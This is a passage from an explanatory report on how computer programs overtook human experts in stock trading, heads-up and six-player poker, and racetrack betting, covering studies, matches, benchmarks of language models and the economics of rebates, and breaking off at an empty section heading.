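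*Artificial Intelligence Gets Real for Investors* (Kumar, 2017) dates the founding of Renaissance Technologies by the mathematician James Simons to 1982. David Shaw, who had worked at Morgan Stanley, founded the investment firm D. E. Shaw in 1988. Renaissance has the strongest record of any trading firm. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of it, *The Man Who Solved the Market*, puts the average return of its Medallion fund from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after. No human stock picker has a comparable record over so long a period. Medallion is the closest finance comes to a routine lead for algorithms over human experts, but it is one secretive fund doing one kind of trading, and it stopped taking outsiders' money long ago.

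### The losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many funds that used such methods lost money together. Khandani and Lo (2007) report in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* that some of the most consistently profitable funds were down 5% to 30% for the month. Stock indexes barely moved on the first two days of heavy losses. On Friday, August 10, the price moves that had hurt the funds largely reversed.

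Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades, so they simulated a basic strategy that buys yesterday's losers and sells yesterday's winners. With *N* stocks, the amount held in each is

weight = −(stock's return yesterday − average return yesterday) / *N*.

If three stocks return +3%, 0% and −3%, their average return is zero, so the strategy shorts the first, ignores the second and buys the same amount of the third. Like a pairs trade, it profits when prices that have moved apart come back together.

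Khandani and Lo's tentative explanation was that one large fund or bank desk had to sell a portfolio of this kind in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Closing a pairs trade means buying back A and selling B, which pushes their prices further apart. Every other fund with the same trade then loses money, and some cut their positions to limit the damage, which widens the gap again. This can happen without any new mistake by the programs, as long as the funds hold the same positions. The rebound on Friday fits a forced sale better than a method that had stopped working. In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo found signs that funds had begun selling in July and continued until the end of the year.

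Borrowing made the losses much larger. By 2006 the basic strategy's average daily return had fallen to 0.13%, which Khandani and Lo linked to the growing amount of money in such funds. When a strategy's return halves, a fund can restore it by borrowing enough to double its positions, but that also doubles its losses. According to CFO, a simulated fund with about eight times leverage lost more than 27% from Tuesday to Thursday and gained about 24% on Friday. If the fund kept its positions throughout, $100 fell to about $73 and then recovered to about $90. A fund that cut its positions on Thursday missed much of the recovery.

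### Why published signals fade

A signal is any fact about a stock that has helped predict its return. Academics have published hundreds. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied what happens to a signal after it is published. Fortune (2012) described an early version of their study, which covered 82 signals from 68 papers. The final version, published in 2016, covered 97. It compared each signal's returns during the years the original researchers had studied, between the end of that data and publication, and after publication.

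On average, returns were 26% lower in the middle period and 58% lower after publication. A signal that had seemed to earn 1% a month would have earned 0.74% before other investors could read about it, and 0.42% afterwards. The first drop mostly reflects luck, since researchers who try many signals will publish some that worked by chance. McLean and Pontiff attributed the rest to investors who read the papers and traded on them. McLean told Fortune that this trading moves prices closer to what the stocks are worth, which makes the strategy less profitable.

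Part of the later drop could have other causes, such as cheaper trading. But the pattern is hard to explain by luck alone, so a program that beat the market in old data may have no edge left by the time anyone reads about it. The remaining 42% is also measured before trading costs, so some of these signals may no longer make money.

### Funds run by rules and funds run by people

The evidence for programs is much weaker among funds that hold stocks for months or years, which have fewer chances to test their predictions than a program trading every day. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared *systematic* hedge funds, whose trades follow coded rules, with *discretionary* ones, whose managers make the decisions. The initial sample had more than 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014, including funds that had since closed. A fund counted as systematic if its description contained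 words such as "algorithm", "computer" or "statistical".

The comparison covered equity funds, which trade stocks, and macro funds, which bet on markets such as currencies, bonds and stock indexes. Harvey and colleagues then removed the part of each group's return that came from well-known sources of risk and return, such as owning stocks or bonds, leaving what is called alpha. Dividing alpha by its volatility gives the appraisal ratio, a relative of the Sharpe ratio. All returns are yearly, after fees and above the interest on cash.

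| Funds | Return | Alpha | Volatility of alpha | Appraisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, systematic | 5.0% | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.44 |
| Macro, discretionary | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Equity, systematic | 2.9% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.35 |
| Equity, discretionary | 4.1% | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Programs had a slightly better ratio in both groups. The largest gap was between the macro funds, at 3.3 percentage points of alpha a year. If the two kinds of fund were equally good, a gap that large could still arise by luck about one time in ten. Among equity funds, there was almost no difference in alpha.

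Even the macro result depends on which strategies count as well known. Many systematic macro funds follow trends, buying what has recently risen and selling what has fallen. Harvey and colleagues did not subtract the return from a simple version of this strategy, because it was not widely documented in 1996. That is a fair way to judge what the funds achieved at the time, but it credits them with a method that anyone can now copy. Their adjustment also added 3.2 points to the systematic macro funds' alpha, because the funds tended to do well in turbulent markets, as options do, and such protection is usually expensive. Several of the researchers worked for or advised Man Group, which runs a large systematic business.

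Which fund an investor chose mattered more than whether people or rules ran it. Within each group, a fund at the 75th percentile earned 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points more a year than one at the 25th. Investors still preferred people. At the end of 2014, systematic funds made up 31% of hedge funds but managed 26% of the money. The distinction between systematic and discretionary funds has also become less useful, as many discretionary funds now use machine learning to help their managers decide.

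### Programs against stock analysts

Stock analysts' predictions are easier to score because they are published. Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli (2022), in *Human Versus Machine*, studied "robo-analysts", firms whose programs produce buy and sell recommendations with some human help. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Man versus Machine* (2020), covers about 75,000 reports from seven firms over 15 years. Portfolios that followed the programs' buy recommendations beat a risk-adjusted benchmark by 6.4% to 6.9% a year, compared with 1.2% to 1.7% for those that followed human analysts' buy recommendations.

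The programs did no better than people at choosing stocks to sell. If anything, the stocks they rated as sells went on to do well. Sells made up 24% of the programs' ratings, compared with 6% of human analysts' ratings, according to The Irish Times' *Who needs human analysts when you've got robo-analysts?* Analysts at brokerages have reasons to avoid sell ratings, which may annoy companies that could give the firm business. Some of the programs' advantage on buys may therefore reflect the analysts' incentives and not a lack of skill, because an analyst who rates a stock a buy while privately thinking it is poor will look like a bad forecaster.

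Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, tried to measure how much of the gap comes from bias of this kind. They built an "AI analyst" from several machine-learning methods and used it to predict stock prices 12 months ahead from company accounts, the text of company disclosures, and industry and economic data. They compared its predictions for 2001 to 2018 with analysts' target prices, from a sample of about 948,000 forecasts by 11,341 analysts. The program's predictions were closer to the eventual price than the analysts' 55.9% of the time.

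They then used machine learning to predict each analyst's bias and subtract it. The corrected analysts beat the program 48.2% of the time, up from 44.2%. Since equal skill would give 50%, the correction closed

(48.2 − 44.2) / (50 − 44.2) = 69%

of the gap. Most of the program's lead over the analysts came from errors so regular that another program could remove them.

The lead is fairly small, and its size changed as the work progressed. An earlier version, Cao, Wang and Yang's *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, gave 53.7% for 2001 to 2016, and IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) gives 54.5%. Cao and colleagues also wrote that they kept improving the model until they were confident it could beat the analysts as a group, which makes the win less surprising. The study applied tools from about 2020 to old data, so analysts in 2001 never faced this competitor,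 and the result doesn't show when programs overtook analysts.

When Cao and colleagues added the analysts' forecasts to the program's inputs, the new version beat the original on 55.8% of forecasts. It also avoided 32% of the program's worst errors and 76% of the analysts'. The analysts helped most with companies in financial distress, companies whose shares rarely trade, and companies whose value lies in assets such as patents and brands. In these cases, an analyst may know something that isn't in the accounts.

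This is the same arrangement as Benter's at the racetrack, where a formula decided how much weight to give the crowd's opinion. Human forecasts were still a useful input up to 2018, but no analyst looked at the program's forecast and improved it, so the study offers little evidence on whether a person should have the final word. The example of chess encouraged Cao and colleagues, who wrote in 2022 that teams of people and engines still had an advantage over engines alone, but that had stopped being true at tournament speeds about five years earlier.

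### The funds that stopped predicting

While researchers compared stock pickers with programs, investors were moving their money to index funds. An index fund buys every stock in an index, such as the S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies, in proportion to each company's size. Vanguard opened the first one for the general public in 1976. Around the end of 2023, index funds in the United States overtook actively managed funds in total assets.

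Index funds need no forecasting skill to beat the average active manager after costs, as the economist William Sharpe explained in 1991. All investors together own the whole market. If index funds hold a proportional slice of it, everyone else together must hold a proportional slice too, so the two groups earn the same return before costs. Active managers cost more, so their customers must on average earn less. This is true however skilled the managers are, and whether they are people or programs, because one manager's gain from a good trade is another investor's loss.

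Suppose the market returns 8% a year, an active fund costs 1% a year and an index fund costs 0.1%. After 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $76,000 in the average active fund and about $98,000 in the index fund. A customer could do better by finding a manager who beats the others, but telling skill from luck can take decades of returns.

Index funds took business from stock pickers without a program first having to beat them. An index fund relies on the judgment of everyone who still trades on an opinion, because their trades set the prices it pays. Anyone could use the stock pickers' combined forecast, because it was already in the price, and few pickers could improve on it by enough to cover their fees.

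### Language models as investors

Large language models can read a company's accounts and news without being specially built for the task. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 company accounts in a standard format, with the names removed, and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. GPT-4 was more accurate than human analysts, even though it had no news or information about the company's industry.

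Kim and colleagues removed the company names because a language model's training data may include the results it is asked to predict. A model trained on text from 2023 and asked to pick stocks as though it were January 2020 may recommend a vaccine maker, using information about the pandemic that no investor had at the time. Hiding the names helps, but a company's exact figures can identify it almost as well. Good earnings forecasts may also be of little use to an investor if the stock price already reflects them.

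A clean test uses only events after a model's training, and preferably real money. In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 ran such a test in a contest called Alpha Arena, giving six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model made a small profit. The other four lost heavily, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which lost more than 60%.

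These results are nearly worthless as a ranking. The models could trade with borrowed money, and at ten times leverage a 3% price move changes an account by 30%. Each model traded only once, during a single period in one unusually volatile market, and no professional traders took part. The models are also out of date. Every live test has this problem, because developers replace their models every few months, before any can build a record long enough to separate skill from luck. Tests on old data can cover many years, but the model may have been trained on that data. As of late 2026, there is no good public evidence on whether a language model picks stocks better or worse than a skilled professional.

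### What happened to the jobs and the profits

Even so, employment in trading fell. Global Trading's *The Disappearance of the Human Trader* cites figures from the research firm Coalition showing that the banks' headcount fell 35%, from 49,200 in 2010 to 32,200 in 2019. Programs were only one cause, since banks also cut back after the financial crisis. Jack Hughes, who started in the business in 1976, expected some of this but did not expect the huge trading floors of the early 2000s to become obsolete so quickly.

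Much of the remaining work went to people with different skills. By 2017, about 9,000 Goldman Sachs employees, a third of the staff, were computer engineers. Marty Chavez, a Goldman executive, said one engineer could replace four currency traders. By 2020, the bank's electronic stock-trading business had five engineers for every salesperson, its head told Fortune (2020). Tom Davenport of Babson College expected the pay of Goldman's remaining managing directors to rise, because fewer junior people would share the profits.

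The firms with the programs did not keep all the gains either. Unlike a chess engine, which plays just as well after a million people have downloaded it, a trading program earns less when others copy it. Suppose a program correctly values a stock at $20 when it is selling for $19.50. The first firm to notice can buy at around $19.50 and make nearly 50 cents a share. Once ten firms have the same program, they bid the price up to nearly $20, and the forecast earns almost nothing even though it is just as accurate.

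High-frequency trading quickly became less profitable, though human traders did not take the business back. Between 2009 and 2014, its share of US stock trading fell only from 60% to 50%, while Deutsche Bank Research estimates that the firms' American revenue fell from $7.2 billion to $1.3 billion. The firms had to pay more for fast connections, and opportunities disappeared sooner. Their profit per share had roughly halved by 2015.

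Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected everything, nobody could earn back the cost of research, and people would stop doing it. Copying therefore can't remove every edge, and some profit has to remain for whoever does the best research. Medallion kept its edge for decades partly by keeping its methods secret and limiting its size, so that its own trades would not use up the opportunities it found. If a firm licensed a program like Medallion's to every bank, all of their traders would forecast better, but most would not make more money.

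## Poker programs beat the professionals, 2007 to 2026

Poker professionals, like traders, make money from other people's mistakes. But the timeline is much clearer in poker than in finance, because universities built most of the programs that overtook the professionals, published the methods and tested the programs in public matches.

All of these matches used Texas hold'em, in which players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones and bet as the shared cards appear. The size of each bet is fixed in limit hold'em, while in no-limit a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. Most matches were between two players, a format called heads-up.

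### Why chess methods failed

Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that a poker program can't work out one part of the game in isolation. The earlier bets are clues to the opponent's hidden cards, and what they reveal depends on how the opponent would have played every other hand. A chess engine doesn't have this problem, because it can search ahead from the current position without considering how the game got there.

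Unlike a strong chess move, a bluff stops working if the opponent knows it is coming. Ganzfried (2015) shows why with a simplified game in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*. The pot holds $100, and one player, who has the winning hand half the time and knows when they do, can bet another $100. If the player never bluffs, the opponent folds to every bet, and the player averages $50. If the player also bets every losing hand, the opponent always calls, and the player again averages $50. The best plan is to bet every winning hand and a random half of the losing ones. One bet in three is then a bluff, so the opponent, who risks $100 to win $200, does equally well by calling or folding, and the player averages $75.

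A poker program has to find the right probability for each of its actions. Poker also involves so much luck that proving a program is better than a person takes a very long match.

### Learning from regret

In 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues published the method behind most of the later programs, counterfactual regret minimisation, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. It builds on a simple rule called regret matching. After each round, the program compares what each possible action would have earned with what it actually earned, and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. In the next round,

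chance of choosing an action = its regret / sum of all the positive regrets.

The program never chooses an action with negative regret unless no action has positive regret, in which case it chooses at random. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If the program plays rock against paper, it scores −1. Paper would have tied, so its regret rises by 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret rises by 2. The table continues the game for two more rounds, with numbers in the order rock, paper, scissors.

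| Round | Program | Opponent | Regret added | Total regret | Chances in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

After three losses in a row, the program has arrived at the ideal strategy, which is to play each action a third of the time. That is partly a coincidence, and the next round will move the strategy away from equal thirds. But if two copies of the program play each other for long enough, the average of all the strategies each has used gets closer and closer to equal thirds.

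In poker, the program keeps a separate regret total for every situation it can distinguish by its own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far. It weights each regret by a "counterfactual" probability, the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that situation if the program always tried to reach it. If calling a bet would have earned $40 more than folding, in a situation that would arise in 1% of hands, the regret for not calling rises by 40 cents. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret can't exceed the sum of these regrets, so a program can improve its whole strategy by improving each decision separately.

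The method needs no records of human games, but it needs memory for every possible situation. Limit hold'em had too many situations for the computers of 2007, so Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands and solved the smaller game. Two billion rounds of practice took less than 14 days on four processors.

### What an unexploitable strategy guarantees

The method approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes each seat equally often can't lose on average, even to an opponent who knows the strategy. Researchers measure how far a program is from this by its exploitability, the average amount it would lose to an opponent who played perfectly against it.

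The guarantee holds only on average and before the fee that a casino or website takes from each pot. It also doesn't mean the program will win as much as possible. Someone who always plays rock will break even against a program that plays equal thirds, although an opponent who always played paper would win every round. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. Playing a sound action too often loses nothing against an equilibrium strategy, because that strategy doesn't adapt, but choosing a wrong action loses money. Poker is so complicated that people make many errors of the second kind, so a program can win steadily without studying its opponents.

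With three or more players the guarantee disappears, since two opponents can hurt a third through their play against each other.

### Limit hold'em, 2007 to 2015

The University of Alberta's program Polaris first played professionals in July 2007. To reduce the effect of luck, Phil Laak and Ali Eslami played it at the same time in separate rooms, and each was dealt the cards that the program held in the other room. According to the Computer Poker Research Group's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, the pair finished $395 ahead over 3,990 hands. That is about 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand (10 mbb/g), far too little to show which side was better.

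A year later Polaris played a team of seven professionals, winning three matches, losing two and drawing one. The results published by the Computer Poker Research Group (2008) add up to a lead of $195,000 for the program, which was only 195 big blinds. *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008) gives the length of each live match as 500 hands per player. If the two remote matches were equally long, Polaris won by about 33 mbb/g over 6,000 hands. This was the first win for a program over professionals in a public match, but it could easily have been luck. Harris also reports that the new version could switch between strategies, so the players had trouble adjusting to it or comparing notes.

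By 2015 luck no longer mattered in judging whether a program could beat professionals at heads-up limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program that followed a strategy for the full game without grouping any hands. It was computed with a faster version of the regret method that resets negative totals to zero, so an action that once looked bad is tried again as soon as it proves useful. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and produced a strategy exploitable by only 0.986 mbb/g.

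Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play would be too short to reliably distinguish an edge below 1 mbb/g from luck. Someone who played 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day over 70 years would play about 61 million hands, which would be too few even if that person knew the perfect counter-strategy and never made a mistake. In 1997, the researchers Koller and Pfeffer had written of solving full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so."

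Cepheus also made it possible to measure how strong earlier programs were. The 2008 Polaris lost to it by only 22 mbb/g, which professionals would consider a small margin, but an opponent that fully exploited Polaris's weaknesses could have won 235. A program can therefore do well in matches while having large weaknesses that its opponents haven't found. Cepheus beat even the strongest of five tiers of visitors to its website by 87 mbb/g. Those visitors weren't necessarily professionals, but by then Cepheus would almost certainly have won a long match against a professional too. Programs began to beat professionals routinely at limit hold'em sometime between 2008 and 2015, but there were too few matches to narrow down the date.

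### Claudico's disputed defeat

No-limit hold'em is far larger than the limit game, with about 10^161 decision points compared with 10^14. In April and May 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 80,000 hands in a Pittsburgh casino against four of the best heads-up specialists, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. The professionals won by 732,713 chips, or 92 mbb/g.

The university called this a tie. In its announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, Spice and Watts (2015) wrote that the lead was not quite large enough to be statistically significant. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans". Both were describing the same calculation, in which the result was significant at the 90% level but not at the usual 95%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes the result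 as on the very edge of statistical significance.

"Tie" was a misleading word for the result. Equally skilled players would produce a gap this large between 5% and 10% of the time, so the test didn't rule out equal skill, but it wasn't evidence for it either. The best single estimate was that the professionals were ahead by nearly twice the 50 mbb/g they regard as a sizable margin.

The individual scores are less informative. The Robot Report lists Li ahead by 529,033 chips, Polk ahead by 213,671, Kim ahead by 70,491 and Les behind by 80,482. Li and Kim received mirrored cards, as did Polk and Les, so much of the luck cancels out only in each pair's total. Li and Kim together won about 600,000 chips, and Polk and Les about 133,000.

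Claudico was still a strong player. Ganzfried points out that Polk had once beaten another leading professional by 247 mbb/g over 15,000 hands, and Kim had beaten one by 139. *Claudico* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) described the program as the first to compete with the very best human no-limit players.

### What changed before Libratus

Claudico's biggest weakness was the way it handled unexpected bets. Its makers had computed its strategy in advance for a simplified game with only a few bet sizes. When a person bet some other amount, the program treated it as one of the nearest sizes it knew. In one of Ganzfried's examples, an opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, or 20% of the pot. The closest options in the simplified game are no bet and a bet of 25%. One time in six, Claudico would respond as though there had been no bet, and the rest of the time as though the bet had been 25%.

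These errors grew over the course of a hand. In one hand, Claudico had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips but was following a strategy for a player who had put in about 7,000. It folded, even though calling was worthwhile with only about a 25% chance of winning. The professionals knew about the problem and tried to exploit it. Claudico recalculated its strategy with the correct pot size only for the last round of betting.

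According to Communications of the ACM, the team scrapped Claudico after the match and built a new program, Libratus. Like Claudico, Libratus began with a strategy for a simplified game, but it recalculated much earlier in the hand, from the third of the four betting rounds at the latest. When the opponent made a bet that wasn't in the simplified game, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that exact bet included.

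Libratus's recalculation was also harder to exploit. Claudico had assumed that its opponent had followed the precomputed strategy up to that point, so a person could gain by playing differently. Libratus searched for a new strategy that would leave the opponent no better off than the old one, whatever cards the opponent held. It did this by solving a modified game in which the opponent could either play on or take a payment equal to the hand's estimated value under the old strategy.

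Brown and Sandholm measured the effect in a small version of poker by having an opponent use a bet size missing from the program's simplified game. A program that rounded the bet was exploitable by 1,465 mbb/g, and one that recalculated safely by 119 mbb/g. In the full game, Libratus's precomputed strategy alone roughly tied with the team's previous best program, while the complete Libratus beat it by 63 mbb/g. This is good evidence that most of the advance came from calculating during play.

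Libratus also used the professionals' play to find and fix weaknesses in its strategy. It recorded which bet sizes they had favoured in the first round of betting, selected about three that its strategy handled poorly, and computed responses overnight.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists, including Les and Kim from the first match. It finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is a margin of 147 mbb/g, and Brown and Sandholm put the probability of such a result by luck at 0.0002. Libratus also beat each of the four individually. The team's program had lost the first match by 92 mbb/g less than 21 months earlier.

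### DeepStack and Pluribus

A few weeks before the Libratus match, another program, DeepStack, had beaten professionals at the same game. Developed in Alberta and at two universities in Prague, DeepStack recalculated its strategy at every decision. It looked only a few actions ahead and used neural networks to estimate the value of each possible hand beyond that. Moravčík and colleagues trained one of the networks on ten million random poker situations they had already solved. During play, each calculation took less than five seconds on a single graphics card.

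DeepStack won by a very large and clearly significant margin, 492 mbb/g over about 44,000 hands. But Brown and Sandholm objected that its opponents did not specialise in heads-up play. The opponents had also signed up to play online for modest prizes. DeepStack's margin therefore probably reflects the choice of opponents as much as the program's skill, and Libratus has the better claim to the first win over top players.

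Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker in 2019. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports that it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won by 48 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per hand), after a method called AIVAT subtracted an estimate of the luck in each hand. If Pluribus were no better than the professionals, it would do this well about 3% of the time. Equilibrium play doesn't guarantee against losing with six players, so the match was the only real evidence that the approach worked in that game. Computing Pluribus's basic strategy would have cost about $150 at cloud prices.

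| Year | Program | Game | Hands | Program's margin (mbb/g) | Evidence of a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Polaris | Limit, two players | 3,990 | −10 | None |
| 2008 | Polaris | Limit, two players | About 6,000 | +33 | Weak |
| 2015 | Claudico | No-limit, two players | 80,000 | −92 | Fairly strong |
| 2016 | DeepStack | No-limit, two players | About 44,000 | +492 | Very strong |
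| 2017 | Libratus | No-limit, two players | 120,000 | +147 | Very strong |
| 2019 | Pluribus | No-limit, six players | 10,000 | +48 | Fairly strong |

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would achieve various feats (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). The median answer was three years for playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Libratus won its match within a year of the survey and Pluribus won exactly three years after it, so the forecast was about right and perhaps slightly too cautious. Nobody can test it literally, because the World Series does not admit programs and its main tournament has so many entrants that the best player in the world would rarely win it.

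### Solvers and the new way to study

A *solver* is a program that applies these methods to one situation at a time. The user enters the shared cards, the size of the pot, the allowed bets and the hands each player might hold, and the solver calculates how often to bet, call or fold with each hand. Piotrek Lopusiewicz, a Polish programmer, began selling one called PioSOLVER in 2015. Professionals could then check decisions they had argued about for years. *How A.I. Conquered Poker*, a 2022 article in the New York Times Magazine, describes high-stakes players who built their games around studying with solvers.

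Strong players had long said that the dealer in heads-up limit hold'em should start by raising or folding instead of calling, and Cepheus's play supports that advice. As the dealer, it starts with a call only 0.06% of the time. When it isn't the dealer, it plays more hands than most people do. In no-limit, Claudico sometimes bet many times the size of the pot, which people rarely did. Kim told Ganzfried that the professionals had analyzed these bets and found that they made money, even though Claudico often bluffed with the wrong hands.

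A person can't memorise a solver's answers for every situation, so skill still matters, but much of it is now remembering those answers and generalising from them. A solver, like a trading program, also becomes less valuable to each player as others buy it, because opponents who have studied make fewer mistakes, which leaves less money to win.

### Bots and forbidden help online

An online bot can make money without beating professionals, by playing against weak players around the clock. Suppose a bot wins two big blinds per hundred hands after fees, in a game with a $1 big blind. If it plays 500 hands an hour across several tables, it makes $10 an hour. An operator with a hundred such accounts makes $1,000 an hour. In 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek traced one large bot operation to a group that had started out as students in Siberia.

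Poker sites ban bots and confiscate their balances. Partypoker announced in 2019 that it had closed 277 bot accounts in four months and taken about $735,000 from them. In 2020 GGPoker banned 40 accounts and confiscated about $1.2 million over forbidden software, including "real-time assistance". A player using real-time assistance consults a solver's answers during the hand, which is harder to detect than a bot because a person is moving the mouse. These figures count only the cheats a site caught and chose to announce, so they can't show how common cheating is or whether it is growing.

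Poker also has no good date for when human help stopped being useful to programs, because poker sites treat playing with a program as cheating. Chess had tournaments that welcomed teams of people and engines. A person could in principle still help an equilibrium poker program by spotting a weak opponent's habits and departing from the equilibrium to exploit them.

### Live poker kept growing

Programs have not driven people away from live tournaments. The main event of the World Series of Poker, which costs $10,000 to enter, reached an earlier peak of 8,773 entries in 2006, before a crackdown on online poker in the United States. It had 6,420 entries in 2015, the year of Cepheus and Claudico. It set a record of 10,112 in 2024, with about $94 million in prize money, and had 9,735 entries and about $90.5 million in 2025.

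These figures show that poker is popular, but not that professionals are earning more. Players' entry fees fund the prizes, so a larger prize pool is split among more people. Professionals depend on weaker players continuing to turn up, and a live table is one of the few places where a weak player can be fairly sure of facing only people.

Solvers have caused trouble even there. During the 2024 final, the eventual winner repeatedly consulted friends beside the table who were running poker software on a laptop. The organisers tightened their rules on electronic help for 2025.

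### Language models at the table

General language models were still well behind the specialised programs in early 2026. Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker training company GTO Wizard, had 14 models each play 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit against the company's own program. The models had no tools or special training, and all of them lost.

| Player | Average loss (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
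| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 |
| A program that always folds | 646 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. Less than three years later, OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.3, lost about a quarter as much as constant folding would. Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition, in 2018, lost to GTO Wizard's program by 194 mbb/g in 2022. GPT-5.3 therefore did about as well as a champion poker program from eight years earlier, though GTO Wizard may have improved its own program between the two tests.

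Some of the remaining errors were basic. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. It was also predictable. When the opponent opened with a raise, it raised back only with its very best hands, so an observant player would know to fold. GTO Wizard's program couldn't exploit this pattern because it doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a good professional might have beaten GPT-5.3 by a wider margin.

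Other researchers have reported better results. *PokerSkill* (May 2026) reported expert-level play from language models without additional training or a solver. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) studies models that can use outside tools. A language model with access to a good solver could play about as well as the solver, and whether the model or the solver chose the bet would make little difference to a website trying to catch cheats.

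## Betting after the models won, 2001 to 2026

American racetracks compete for gamblers who bet with computer programs and offer them discounts, whereas online poker sites ban such programs. Computer-assisted wagering (CAW) teams spread through American racing in the early 2000s, using methods much like Benter's, and now supply between a fifth and a third of the money bet on US races. Over the same period, other people's betting has fallen by more than half after inflation. The programs' dominance of skilled betting is one possible cause of that decline.

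### How the teams bet

The largest CAW platform is Elite Turf Club. Its president, Scott Daruty, distinguished CAW players from other bettors by their speed of more than six bets a second in BloodHorse's *Elite Turf Club President on Computer-Assisted Wagering*. Most of the programs can send hundreds a second, according to Daily Racing Form's *NYRA sets date for implementation of further computer-assisted wagering restrictions* (2026). The company that processes Elite's bets can accept up to 2,000 a second from one customer, according to *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering* (2024), a letter from Elite to California's racing regulator. Elite then had between 12 and 20 customers, each with hired staff and required to bet at least $20 million a year.

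Critics often complain that these customers have direct access to the betting pools. Elite denies this, saying that these customers' bets pass through the same processing company as many ordinary online bets and that they see the same odds. But CAW teams connect to the processor with software they build, while other customers enter bets by hand.

A bettor who has worked with the teams told Roeder (2023, *Winning Edge*) that they look for two kinds of opportunity. Some bets exploit inconsistencies between pools on the same race, and others back horses whose chances are better than the odds imply. Both depend on the final odds, and a large bet changes those odds, so most programs wait to bet until the horses are entering the starting gate.

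People who bet earlier can't react to late changes in the odds. At Del Mar in California in July 2025, a horse called Nanci Griffith showed odds of 18–1 as the gate opened and about 6–1 when she won. A $2 bet paid $14.80 instead of the $38 her backers had expected.

### How a rebate turns a loss into a profit

A CAW platform pays the racetrack a "host fee" for the right to bet into its pools. It can return most of what is left of the takeout, the track's cut, to the bettor. Thoroughbred Daily News' *Computer Assisted Wagering* (2024) gives the formula:

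maximum rebate = takeout − host fee − other fees.

With a takeout of 20% and fees of 7%, the rebate can be as high as 13%. At that rate, a team that bets $100 million in a year receives $13 million in rebates. If it collects $92 million from its bets, the rate of return that experts attributed to the most successful teams, it loses $8 million on the bets and makes $5 million overall. The average bettor would collect $80 million by betting the same amount, so the team's forecasts are far better than average but not good enough to make a profit without the rebate.

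A rebate also makes more bets profitable. With a 20% takeout, a horse that has attracted a fifth of the money must win more than 25% of the time for an ordinary bettor to profit, but only about 22% of the time for one who receives a 13% rebate on every dollar staked.

Some teams can profit without rebates. Betting records reviewed by Thoroughbred Daily News show that Elite's players can collect, before any rebate, more than 105% of what they stake. Rebates vary by track and type of bet. Roeder puts the typical rate at about 10%, but Santa Anita charges such a high host fee on bets to win that almost nothing is left for rebates.

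The CAW teams' skill lowers other bettors' returns. Elite Turf Club calculated this effect for a $100,000 pool with a 20% takeout, where the winners share $80,000. If the teams stake $20,000 and get back 90% of it, they take $18,000, leaving $62,000 for the people who staked the other $80,000. Those people get back 77.5%, as though the takeout were 22.5%. If the teams' share of the pool rises to 30%, the same calculation gives an effective takeout of 24.3% for everyone else.

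Elite argues that excluding its customers would only let the next-best bettors win the money. That is partly right, since skilled bettors have always profited at others' expense. But the next-best bettors presumably have a smaller edge, since otherwise they would already be winning as much as Elite's customers.

### Estimates of the computers' share

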